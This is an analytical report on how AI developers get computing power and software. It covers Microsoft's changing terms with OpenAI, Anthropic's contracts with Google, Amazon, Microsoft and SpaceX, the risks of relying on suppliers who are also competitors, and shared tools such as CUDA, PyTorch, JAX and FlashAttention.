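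Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on new terms in October 2025. Microsoft supported OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, while OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had invested. OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Azure, except for American national security customers.

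Microsoft may have been glad to give up the right. OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending, far more than Microsoft would have wanted to finance, according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025). The new Azure commitment is about 18 percent of that total.

By then OpenAI had signed a contract with Oracle, reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years, and was also renting from Google, one of its main competitors. Six days after the October settlement, it announced a $38 billion contract with Amazon. According to Index.vn, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to that contract in February 2026, and Amazon promised OpenAI an investment of as much as $50 billion. TokenFeed reported that the first payment was $15 billion and that the rest depended on conditions the companies didn't specify. OpenAI ended its exclusive reliance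 on Microsoft partly by accepting the same kind of deal from Amazon, an investment tied to cloud spending.

The Amazon deal also strained Microsoft's remaining exclusivity. Amazon would be the only outside cloud company to distribute a new OpenAI product for businesses, but Microsoft still had sole rights to host the API. According to TokenFeed, neither side wanted a court to decide whether the two contracts conflicted.

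In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement to let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud, although they will normally appear on Azure first (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft stopped sharing its revenue with OpenAI, but OpenAI still pays Microsoft the same percentage of its own revenue, up to a total that The Information put at $38 billion. At 20 percent, OpenAI would reach that limit after $190 billion in revenue, if the limit counts only payments under the new terms.

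### Microsoft as a host for OpenAI's competitors

Microsoft also began working with other developers while OpenAI was finding other hosts. In May 2025 it started offering xAI's Grok models on Azure, even though Musk was suing both Microsoft and OpenAI. That September it added Anthropic's Claude to Copilot, its assistant for office work, though the models still ran in other companies' data centers.

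The larger step came in November 2025, when Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Azure and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, alongside Nvidia. Anthropic already had large contracts with Amazon and Google.

These deals help developers in different ways. When Azure offers Grok to its customers, xAI gains sales but no extra computing power for training, which it does in its own data centers. Anthropic's contract gives it access to servers that might otherwise have gone to OpenAI. That contract is about an eighth the size of OpenAI's latest Azure commitment, so Microsoft still supplies far more to OpenAI, but less exclusively than in 2020, when it reserved its best machine for OpenAI alone.

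Microsoft is also building models to compete with both companies. In March 2024 it hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, to run its AI division. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft could "now" pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) alone or with other partners, which implies that its earlier contract had restricted this. Microsoft announced its own frontier models in June 2026 (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*), and more followed in November (Dotson, 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI continuous*).

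Microsoft therefore has a new reason to keep computing power from OpenAI, since it owns all of its own models but only about 27 percent of OpenAI. But it could lose a lot of revenue by doing so. Bishop reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) that OpenAI brought in $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11 percent of the company's total and more than it earned from either Xbox or search and advertising.

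If Microsoft started delivering late, OpenAI could give more of its work to Oracle, Google or Amazon. It couldn't move everything quickly, because it has promised Azure so much business. Even if all of that $10 billion a quarter counted toward the $250 billion commitment, OpenAI would need more than six years to meet it.

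## Amazon, Google and SpaceX as suppliers to their competitor Anthropic

Anthropic never gave a cloud company exclusivity, whereas OpenAI took six years to get out of an exclusive contract with one. Anthropic has taken money from both Amazon and Google since 2023, and it now rents computing capacity from Microsoft and SpaceX as well. All four companies develop models that compete with Anthropic's Claude: Amazon's Nova, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's MAI models, and SpaceX's Grok, which came with Musk's AI company xAI.

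According to Huang, this began because Nvidia left Anthropic's early funding to Amazon and Google, which got a large user for their chips in return. He told Patel that Nvidia had never made outside investments of that size, and that he doubted it could have afforded to even if he had understood the need.

As another reason, Patel suggested that Nvidia's 70 percent margin leaves room for a worse chip to win on price. Huang answered that the companies behind custom chips, such as Broadcom, earn margins of about 65 percent. On those figures, a chip that costs $3,000 to make sells for $10,000 at Nvidia's margin and about $8,600 at Broadcom's, so the buyer saves 14 percent. The saving is modest per chip but large for a company spending tens of billions of dollars.

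Huang's account explains how Anthropic's supplier relationships began better than why they grew. By September 2026 Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Nvidia was one of its shareholders. Anthropic could have bought almost any chip, yet it was still increasing its commitments to Google.

### The deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia

Amazon invested about $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years and get up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. It was already using over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The agreement covers Trainium2 through Trainium4, with an option on later generations, according to IT Brief Australia's *Anthropic expands Amazon tie-up in USD $5 billion deal* (2026). It also includes tens of millions of cores of Graviton,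 Amazon's general-purpose processor.

Anthropic gets Google's TPUs in two ways. It rents some in Google's cloud, under a contract signed in March 2026, and leases TPU systems through Broadcom, Google's design partner. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates the agreement with Google and Broadcom to April 6, and Patel described it as covering several gigawatts.

The leasing works roughly like this:

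1. A company set up for the purpose borrows money and buys the TPU systems.
2. Anthropic leases the systems and pays rent, which repays the lenders.
3. Broadcom guarantees most of the debt in case the rent stops.

Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of one such company's roughly $35 billion of debt, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors. Google gives lenders similar protection on some projects. Epoch AI explains that lenders know little about how Anthropic would get through a bad decade, while Broadcom and Google have longer records and steadier income. Their backing makes the loans cheaper, and both companies gain when more TPUs are used.

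Anthropic's $30 billion Azure contract, announced on November 18, 2025 together with the investments from Microsoft and Nvidia, initially covered up to one gigawatt of Nvidia systems.

Anthropic disclosed the terms that October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The cloud minimums below come from the amended version of November 2, as reported by Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The SpaceX terms come from the October filing.

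| Supplier | Main chips | Spending | Term | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | Trainium | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
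| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5bn | May 2026 to 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the three minimums whether or not it uses the servers. For example, if it had spent only $100 billion with Amazon by 2036, it would normally have to pay the remaining $10 billion.

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in April and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Google bought $10 billion of shares and offered up to $20 billion more through 2030, with part of that depending on revenue targets. Even if Anthropic draws all of it, this new money would cover only 18 percent of the minimum it owes Amazon and 25 percent of what it owes Google. Most of the payments must come from customers or other investors, so these deals are less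 circular than the ones that worried the FTC staff.

Amazon and Google get little formal control in return. The shares they bought in 2026 carry no votes, and the agreements cap Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, although each can waive its own cap.

### What SpaceX and Anthropic each filed

Accounts of the SpaceX deal disagree, partly because the terms changed twice. Jing dates the deal to April and guesses that it involves Stargate, which is OpenAI's project. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on May 20, dates the agreements to May and places the chips in Colossus and Colossus II, the company's two data centers in the Memphis area. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the later filings.

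| Filing | Monthly fee | Total | When either side may give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, May 20 | $1.25bn through May 2029 | Nearly $45bn | No waiting period mentioned |
| SpaceX, June 12 | $1.25bn through May 2029 | About the same | After the first three months |
| Anthropic, October 26 | About $3.1bn once SpaceX delivers everything | Up to $120.5bn | From January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |

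The June version covered about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, which works out at roughly $5.27 per chip per hour.

SpaceX wanted the short notice period, as Musk said publicly in May. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later asked whether the company had considered filing the contracts in full, SpaceX replied that it didn't substantially depend on them, because either side could leave on short notice and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". It also told investors that it could take the capacity back for its own projects.

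That reply has aged badly. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported in October that the customer was Anthropic. By late November SpaceX was offering 50,000 H200s below the market rent after Anthropic chose not to renew them. (Since neither main agreement allows notice before January, those chips were probably under a separate arrangement or were due to leave when a fixed period ended.)

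### Adding up the commitments

Estimates of Anthropic's compute commitments based on its filing differed widely. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion of signed deals to between $125 billion and $150 billion for TPU capacity arriving from 2028 to 2031. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, also counted chip leases and reached as much as $750 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion and expected Anthropic to need more. The November amendment gave a figure of $895.4 billion.

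These totals include both fixed and conditional commitments. The minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to $276.2 billion, and Anthropic can't reduce them by using less. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts another $213.8 billion in deals that someone can still cancel or that depend on a supplier finding money, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal ends if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its facility.

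Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the year after September 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, so these payments alone would use up roughly all of its current revenue. It has the cash to cover a bad year. But Kahn points out that many of its customers can leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic can't leave most of its suppliers.

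Anthropic also warned investors about suppliers that compete with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft need computing power for their own AI, so they could "prioritize their own compute needs". They could also learn about Anthropic's business and capacity needs and use that information to plan their own strategy. Companies list even unlikely risks in disclosures to investors, so the warning isn't evidence that any supplier has done this.

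### Why a competitor would rent to Anthropic

Google, for example, earns rent from Anthropic, owns shares in it and competes with it. Suppose Google makes a 30 percent profit on the $121.3 billion minimum, or about $36 billion. Suppose also that Google's capacity makes Anthropic worth $200 billion more than it would be with its next-best supplier. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, put Google's stake at about 14 percent, so that stake would gain about $28 billion in value.

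Google then comes out ahead unless its own AI business loses more than $64 billion, or 32 cents for each dollar that Anthropic gains. If Anthropic takes most of its new customers from OpenAI, the deal pays. If it takes them mainly from Gemini, Google would have done better to refuse. The profit margin and the $200 billion are invented, and other suppliers face different sums:

| Supplier's situation | Profit lost by refusing | Gain on shares | Loss to its own AI business that cancels the benefit |
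|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 14%, no other tenant | $36bn | $28bn | $64bn |
| Owns 14%, other tenants waiting | $0 | $28bn | $28bn |
| Owns nothing, no other tenant | $36bn | $0 | $36bn |
| Owns nothing, other tenants waiting | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last row resembles the position SpaceX described to the SEC in June. SpaceX has no reported stake in Anthropic, and it said it could easily find other tenants. If both are true, it had no financial reason to prefer Anthropic to a tenant that didn't compete with Grok.

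SpaceX rented to Anthropic anyway, probably because Anthropic had other options. The $200 billion in the example is what Anthropic gains compared with renting from someone else. If Anthropic can get similar servers from Amazon or CoreWeave a month later, a refusal by SpaceX barely slows it down and does little for Grok. Having several suppliers therefore makes each of them more willing to sell. If SpaceX had owned the only large data centers in America, refusing might have been its best move.

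SpaceX also had spare capacity and an expensive AI business to fund. A news item alongside The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* reported that SpaceX was renting out capacity as its own model development faltered. Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, nearly equaled the combined 2025 revenue of SpaceX's space and satellite internet businesses, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*.

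Amazon has less to lose than Google because its own models matter less to its business. It sells Claude to its cloud customers, more than 100,000 of whom use it, and recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026. GeekWire noted that Amazon's April deal with Anthropic came two months after a similar one with OpenAI, so Amazon earns revenue from both companies, whichever is ahead.

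### Google's own demand for TPUs

Every TPU that Google rents to Anthropic is one that Gemini's developers can't use. Google has long been short of capacity. Its finance chief told investors in February 2025 that cloud customers wanted more computing capacity than the company could supply.

In June 2026 Google also agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX, for $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, or about $30 billion in all. Robonomics estimates in *SpaceX* that this covers 110,000 GPUs at about $11.50 per chip per hour. That's more than twice what Anthropic was paying on average in June, so Google probably got newer chips or needed them badly.

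Google enlarged its deal with Anthropic, when it could have tried to hold Anthropic back by keeping more TPUs for itself and renting less from SpaceX. The deal's cloud minimum rose from $111 billion in the draft filing that Parekh described in October to $121.3 billion in November. This is decent but inconclusive evidence that Google's cloud business isn't depriving Anthropic of computing capacity to benefit Gemini. Google may have rented from SpaceX to serve cloud customers who insist on Nvidia chips, and nobody outside Google knows how many TPUs its own researchers asked for and didn't get.

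Google's position as both supplier and competitor will face a harder test if it can't deliver all the chips it has promised. Suppose it expects a million new TPUs in a quarter, half for Anthropic and half for Gemini, and only 900,000 arrive. Google could split the shortfall evenly, or give Gemini its full 500,000 and leave Anthropic with 400,000, a fifth less than planned. If the shortfall persisted, Anthropic might be able to cancel the contract, but canceling wouldn't get it any chips.

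Leasing reduces the risk that Google will reassign Anthropic's TPUs to Gemini, because Google can't easily take back chips that are running in a building another company operates for Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to $125.2 billion of rent under Anthropic Direct, its plan for leased chips in dedicated data centers. Google still controls the design of the next TPU and much of the software, so leasing would protect Anthropic better against a sudden loss of capacity than against gradual neglect by Google.

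### What a host could learn and do

Jing has three worries about Anthropic's deal with SpaceX. SpaceX could learn about Anthropic's work and pass it to the people building Grok. It could provide worse service, less capacity or higher prices at a critical moment. Or it could value the rental income so much that it stops competing hard.

Jing's claim that a host necessarily has access to a customer's training schedule, model design and research priorities is partly right. A host can measure how much power a customer's servers draw and how much data moves between them. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady level for weeks, whereas work for paying users rises and falls with the working day. So a host can probably tell when Anthropic starts training a big model and roughly how big the run is.

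To read the code or copy the model, however, the host would have to get into machines that the customer controls. Cloud contracts normally forbid this, and some newer chips can encrypt data while working on it, which makes it harder for the machine's owner to read it. A host caught doing this would also frighten its other customers. These protections are weaker against an owner with physical access and plenty of time than against a curious employee.

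Anthropic also shares some information deliberately. Its engineers work with Amazon's on the design of Trainium, and Amazon can't tailor the chips to Claude without learning something about how Claude works. Amazon may well learn more about Anthropic's technical plans from those conversations than it could from monitoring Anthropic's electricity use.

SpaceX sees less of Anthropic's research. Tom Brown, who runs computing at Anthropic, said the Colossus capacity would be for inference, meaning running finished models for users, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). SpaceX can therefore see weekly changes in demand for Claude. This information is commercially valuable, particularly because SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's Claude Code.

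The suppliers differ in their power to raise prices. Google has signed for seven years and Amazon for ten. From January 2027, SpaceX can ask for more money and give notice if Anthropic refuses. Anthropic can likewise ask to pay less and give notice if SpaceX refuses, and falling rents in late November gave it the stronger bargaining position. Anthropic said the $5 billion of short-term computing it used in the third quarter cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its long contracts. It plans to replace such short-term capacity as its own leased data centers open.

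Amazon and Google would also hurt themselves by giving Anthropic bad service, because both sell Claude to their own cloud customers and own Anthropic shares that would lose value. Neither reason applies to SpaceX, but it would be annoying a customer that provides about a third of SpaceX's revenue.

Evidence for Jing's last worry, that SpaceX might compete less hard with Anthropic, is mixed. SpaceX was still training Grok 5 at Colossus II when it signed the deal. If its model business was already struggling, as The Information reported, the rental income may be more a result of weaker competition than a cause of it. Either way, a frontier developer that rents out its best machines has less computing power left to catch up.

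### Three chip families and a 90-day notice

Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and also uses some AMD chips. It told investors that it had spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip and cloud company. Few developers could copy this quickly, because code written for one kind of chip needs a lot of rework to run well on another.

Despite this variety, Anthropic is still heavily exposed to one host, SpaceX. Spread evenly over the contract terms, the minimums come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. SpaceX's fee at full delivery is $37.2 billion a year, more than the other three combined. If the four are treated as a market, Google has 23 percent, Amazon 15 percent, Microsoft 9 percent and SpaceX 52 percent. That gives an HHI of about 3,570, the same concentration as 2.8 equal suppliers.

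The sum somewhat overstates Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX, because Anthropic can spend more than its minimums, short-term capacity costs more per chip, and Broadcom, Lambda and others are left out. Nvidia chips in SpaceX's and Microsoft's data centers account for about three-fifths of the spending counted here, so Anthropic has moved partway back toward a supplier it originally did without.

The contracts also limit how much Anthropic gains from being able to switch suppliers. It can't credibly threaten to take its work away from Amazon when it would still have to pay Amazon $110 billion. Its bargaining power comes from the next contract, which each supplier would like to win.

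Some dangers affect all the suppliers at once. They depend on TSMC, which makes all these chips. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX also sell to the American military, so the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in 2026 threatened Anthropic's ties with all four.

Suppose SpaceX gives notice at the first opportunity. Anthropic would lose the capacity under the first agreement by early April 2027 and the rest by the end of May. To replace it, Anthropic would have to:

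1. find servers that already exist and have power,
2. agree on a price and connect them to its own systems,
3. copy its models onto them and tune the software until it runs at full speed, and
4. test the results and move users' requests across gradually.

The third and fourth steps look manageable in 90 days, at least for inference. Claude already runs on all three chip families, and inference consists of many separate requests that Anthropic can send to different places. A large training run would be much harder to move, because it needs thousands of chips wired closely together.

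The main difficulty is finding the servers, since nobody could build them in time. According to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*, SpaceX brought its first Colossus cluster online in 122 days and Colossus II in 91, while an ordinary new 100-megawatt site takes about two years. Even at the Colossus II pace, a builder that already had the chips would miss the deadline by a day.

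If a supplier cut Anthropic off, Anthropic would have to rent whatever capacity others had left idle. Its contract already covered 325,000 GPUs in June, six and a half times the 50,000 H200s that SpaceX was offering to new tenants in November. Those would probably be unavailable if SpaceX was the supplier that cut it off. At November's market rent of $6.53 an hour for an H200, replacing 325,000 chips would cost about $1.55 billion a month, 24 percent more than Anthropic paid in June. Sudden demand on that scale would probably push the price up further. Little of the conditional $213.8 billion is due before October 2027, so most of that new capacity will probably arrive too late to help.

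Losing Amazon would be worse, because dozens of companies rent out Nvidia GPUs but only Amazon offers Trainium. Anthropic would have to replace more than a million chips with a different kind. Its contract with Amazon makes such a loss much less likely, and its longest commitments are to the suppliers that would be hardest to replace.

In either case Anthropic would have to choose between serving its users and training its next model. Taking chips from training would keep Claude running and protect revenue, but it could set Anthropic back months relative to OpenAI and Google. Protecting the training run would mean limiting how much customers can use Claude, and many of them are free to switch to a competitor.

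## The software that developers share, from CUDA to PyTorch and JAX

Every chip maker has its own tools for programming its hardware, but researchers rarely use them directly. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which runs it by calling kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on an accelerator. Nearly all of this software is free, and much of it comes from companies that compete with its users.

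### One multiplication by two routes

A language model spends most of its computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Typically one table represents the text and the other holds part of what the model has learned. A researcher writes the multiplication as one short line of code in either PyTorch or JAX.

On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch usually handles that line as follows:

1. PyTorch checks where the two matrices are, how large they are and what number format they use.
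2. It calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of ready-made matrix kernels, which picks a kernel suited to that size.
3. CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, sends the kernel to the chip.
4. The kernel cuts the answer into tiles. Each processing unit copies the data for one tile into its own fast memory, computes the tile and writes it back to HBM.

An engineer who needs something cuBLAS doesn't offer can write a kernel in Triton, a language from OpenAI. Suppose a model multiplies two matrices and then replaces every negative number in the result with zero. Two separate kernels would write the result to HBM, read it back and write it again. A single Triton kernel can do both steps while the numbers are still in fast memory. Triton's compiler translates the kernel into Nvidia's low-level code, which Nvidia's tools turn into instructions for the chip.

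JAX takes a different route to a TPU:

1. JAX runs the researcher's function once with placeholders instead of real numbers and records every operation.
2. It hands the record to XLA, a compiler that examines the whole program before anything runs.
3. XLA merges steps where it can and works out how to divide the matrices among the chips.
4. Google's TPU software produces the machine code.
5. The TPU streams the matrices through a grid of multipliers, each of which passes its partial result to a neighbor.

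Engineers can also write TPU kernels by hand in Pallas, a part of JAX. JAX runs on Nvidia GPUs too, and PyTorch can run on TPUs.

| Software | Job | Who controls it | License | Users include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Framework | PyTorch Foundation | Open (BSD) | OpenAI, Meta, Mistral |
| JAX | Framework | Google | Open (Apache 2.0) | Google, Anthropic, xAI |
| Triton | Language for kernels | OpenAI | Open (MIT) | OpenAI, PyTorch's own compiler |
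| XLA | Compiler | OpenXLA project, led by Google | Open (Apache 2.0) | JAX users |
| CUDA, cuBLAS | Access to the GPU, ready-made kernels | Nvidia | Closed, free of charge | Everyone on Nvidia GPUs |
| TPU back end | Access to the TPU | Google | Closed, free of charge | Everyone on TPUs |

Under the open licenses in the table, anyone may copy, change and sell the software without publishing the changes. The layers closest to the chips are closed, and Nvidia's CUDA license forbids users from reverse-engineering the code they produce with CUDA's tools in order to run it on another company's chips.

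### Why companies gave the tools away

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that the company worked on it for 20 years and lost money for most of that time. CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips, so every program that depends on it adds to the demand for them. Programmers also prefer a system that runs on many machines, and Huang said that several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use.

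Facebook, now Meta, released PyTorch in 2017. The company didn't sell frameworks, so it lost no revenue by giving PyTorch away, and it gained outside improvements and job applicants who already knew its tools. In 2022 Meta moved PyTorch to an independent foundation whose first governing board included AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Chip makers probably found it easier to assign engineers to PyTorch once Meta no longer owned it.

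Google released JAX in 2018, and people who learn it may later rent Google's TPUs. OpenAI released Triton in 2021. OpenAI buys chips, so it benefits if suppliers other than Nvidia make their chips run Triton kernels, as AMD has done.

### What free tools do for a follower

A newcomer doesn't have to build these tools. In November 2023, about four months after its public launch, xAI presented its first Grok model and said it had built its training system on JAX and Kubernetes, which both came from Google. xAI was therefore using a competitor's software on Nvidia's chips. It also wrote a lot of its own code, so the example doesn't show how much time the shared tools saved.

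Engineers can also take their skills from one employer to another. OpenAI made PyTorch its standard framework in 2020, so someone who leaves Meta for OpenAI already knows the main tool. So do JAX users who move between Google, Anthropic and xAI. A follower that hires the leader's engineers can put them to work quickly, and they bring a good sense of which methods are worth trying. The size of this effect is hard to measure.

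A common framework also lets all its users benefit from one group's speed-up. A clear example is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and four colleagues published in 2022.

In the attention step, a model scores how relevant each piece of a text is to every other piece. A text of 8,192 pieces produces about 67 million scores, or 134 megabytes at two bytes each, and a model repeats this step many times. Ordinary code wrote the whole table of scores to HBM and then read it back. The A100, then Nvidia's leading chip, also has internal memory that is roughly ten times as fast as HBM but holds only about 20 megabytes.

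FlashAttention loads a small block of the text into fast memory, computes that block's scores, adds their effect to a running result and discards them. It also tracks the largest score so far and rescales the running result when it finds a larger one. It never writes the full table of scores to HBM, and its answer is the same as standard attention's apart from rounding.

Dao and colleagues measured how many days it took to train two versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, on eight A100s:

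| Model | Hugging Face's code | Nvidia's Megatron code | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9.5 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 21.0 | 11.5 | 6.9 |

Before FlashAttention, a team with Hugging Face's widely used code needed almost twice as long to train a model as a team with Nvidia's tuned code. Afterward, both could train the larger of the two models tested in 6.9 days, which was three times as fast as before for the first team and about 1.7 times as fast for the second. A leader that had already built the same thing privately would have gained nothing from its release and lost its advantage. The models were tiny by current standards, and the gain for a large one depends on how much of its training time goes to attention.

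PyTorch added FlashAttention in version 2.0, released in March 2023, so many users got it with an ordinary update. But a kernel written for one chip can leave much of the next chip's speed unused. The second version of FlashAttention reached only about 35 percent of an H100's peak speed. A third version raised this to about 75 percent in July 2024, almost two years after Nvidia began shipping the chip. Until then, a developer with better private kernels could get much more speed from the same H100s.

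### Nvidia's engineers inside the labs

Nvidia also helps AI labs directly. Huang told Patel that the number of engineers Nvidia assigns to them is "insane", and that by the time the engineers finish, a lab's model often runs 50 percent faster, or two or three times as fast. He compared Nvidia's GPUs to Formula 1 cars, which most people could drive at a hundred miles an hour but few could push to the limit.

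Huang named no labs, and he was answering a question about whether large customers still need Nvidia's software. He also spoke of tuning either a lab's whole system or one kernel, which can give very different results. If a kernel takes up a fraction f of the running time and becomes k times as fast, the whole program speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/k)

A kernel that takes 30 percent of the time and becomes three times as fast speeds up the whole model by only 25 percent.

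Still, a real doubling across a developer's fleet is worth as much as a second fleet. Nvidia's engineers are therefore another scarce resource that it allocates, and it has not published the order in which developers get their help. Nvidia could send its best engineers to one developer three months before another, and outsiders would find this even harder to notice than a late delivery of chips, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

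It is harder to tell whether the help spreads methods between rivals. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models. In a 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, cited Nvidia records in which staff described helping DeepSeek make large gains in training efficiency through "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Nvidia also proposed offering DeepSeek to businesses as a product to run on Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

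Nvidia told the committee that it works with DeepSeek to promote the AI "ecosystem flywheel" and improve its own products, according to *Moolenaar* (2026). If so, lessons from one customer's problems end up in libraries and chips that every customer can buy. DeepSeek's competitors could also read about its methods in its technical report. OpenAI and Anthropic publish far less about how they train models, and they presumably make visiting engineers promise confidentiality. So Nvidia probably does more to spread faster kernels between them than ideas about model design.

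### What the leading developers keep to themselves

Patel objected that Nvidia's largest customers don't need its libraries, because they can write their own kernels and have to do so to get the last 5 percent of performance. Huang answered that even Triton contains a lot of Nvidia technology in the part that generates code for Nvidia GPUs.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, says in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that OpenAI made its own version of PyTorch long ago, and that Anthropic and other big labs also modified the public tools or built their own. The licenses allow this, so a leading developer can use every public improvement and keep its own private, much like a project in Kokotajlo's model that uses both its own hoard and the common pool.

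Dylan Patel also argues that the biggest gains come from designing the model, its kernels and the chip together. A model's dimensions affect how efficiently a chip can run it. Suppose a layer is 384 numbers wide. It exactly fills three blocks on a chip that works in blocks of 128, but a chip that works in blocks of 256 needs two blocks, which have room for 512 numbers, so a quarter of the multiplying capacity is wasted.

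According to Dylan Patel, DeepSeek designed its V3 model for Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and V4 for Blackwell and Huawei's chips. TPUs run DeepSeek's models badly, though he considers them excellent chips. The chips are also networked differently. Nvidia connects up to 72 GPUs through fast switches, while Google links about 8,000 TPUs without switches, so data travelling between two TPUs may have to pass through others.

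He says OpenAI's models are sparser than Anthropic's, meaning they use a smaller share of their parameters for each piece of text. In his view, TPUs could be a terrible choice for OpenAI, and training on GPUs could be a terrible choice for Anthropic or Google. These developers don't publish their designs, so his claim is hard to check. If he is right, two developers can use the same framework and still have little useful code to share.

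Many smaller companies, by contrast, build on open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others that are suited to Nvidia's chips, so they choose Nvidia even if they never write CUDA code.

### The cost of moving between chips

Moving software to a different kind of chip can take a lot of work. To add TPU support to vLLM, an open program for running trained models, its developers needed a new attention kernel. They also had to reconcile two ways of coordinating chips, because vLLM ran separate programs that exchanged messages, while TPU software works best with one program spread across all the chips.

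Google is trying to remove much of this work. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, April 2026) announced software that runs PyTorch directly on TPUs. PyTorch says TorchTPU will replace PyTorch/XLA, the older route. Programmers can run operations one at a time, as on a GPU, or let TorchTPU merge them as the program runs. Merging makes programs 50 to 100 percent faster, or more, according to the developer news site daily.dev. For the best performance, TorchTPU compiles the whole program with XLA.

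Google's motive is commercial. TechInformed, citing Reuters, describes PyTorch as the framework most AI developers use, and Google wants to weaken the advantage that CUDA gives Nvidia. Meta is helping Google do this. *TorchTPU* (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026), presented at a conference in Paris, called mixed fleets of chips "the new standard" and said that large developers need to be able to move between them.

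TorchTPU was still in private testing in early September 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. SemiAnalysis expected Google to make it open source around mid-October, and it already worked well enough for SemiAnalysis to test Google's newest TPUs on a large Qwen model from Alibaba. With TorchTPU, vLLM can reuse most of its code, but the kernels remain specific to TPUs, so someone still has to rewrite the fastest parts for each chip.

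AI can now do much of that writing. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models repeatedly rewrite and test code, had made an important Gemini kernel 23 percent faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, which suggests the kernel had accounted for about 5 percent of the total. AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5 percent faster. Kernels suit AI well because a computer can check both the answer and the speed. Huang said Nvidia uses "a ton of AI" to write its own kernels, and Dylan Patel thinks AI has already removed part of the protection that CUDA gave Nvidia.

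When porting code takes less work, a developer can more easily leave a supplier that treats it badly. This doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between developers, because the leading developer may have a better unreleased model to write its kernels.

### What the owner of open software can withhold

An open license lets anyone keep using and changing the code already released. If Google stopped publishing JAX, others could continue from the last version. But the license gives nobody a right to the owner's future work, such as new features or early support for a new chip.

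Nvidia's purchase of SchedMD in December 2025 has made this a practical worry. SchedMD develops Slurm, an open-source program that decides which machines run which jobs. Slurm helps run about 60 percent of the world's supercomputers, and Meta, Mistral and Anthropic use it for some tasks, including parts of training, according to Cherney and Nellis of Reuters. Five people told them that some users feared Nvidia would favor itself, for example by writing updates for its own chips before AMD's. Others hoped that Nvidia's money would bring long-awaited improvements.

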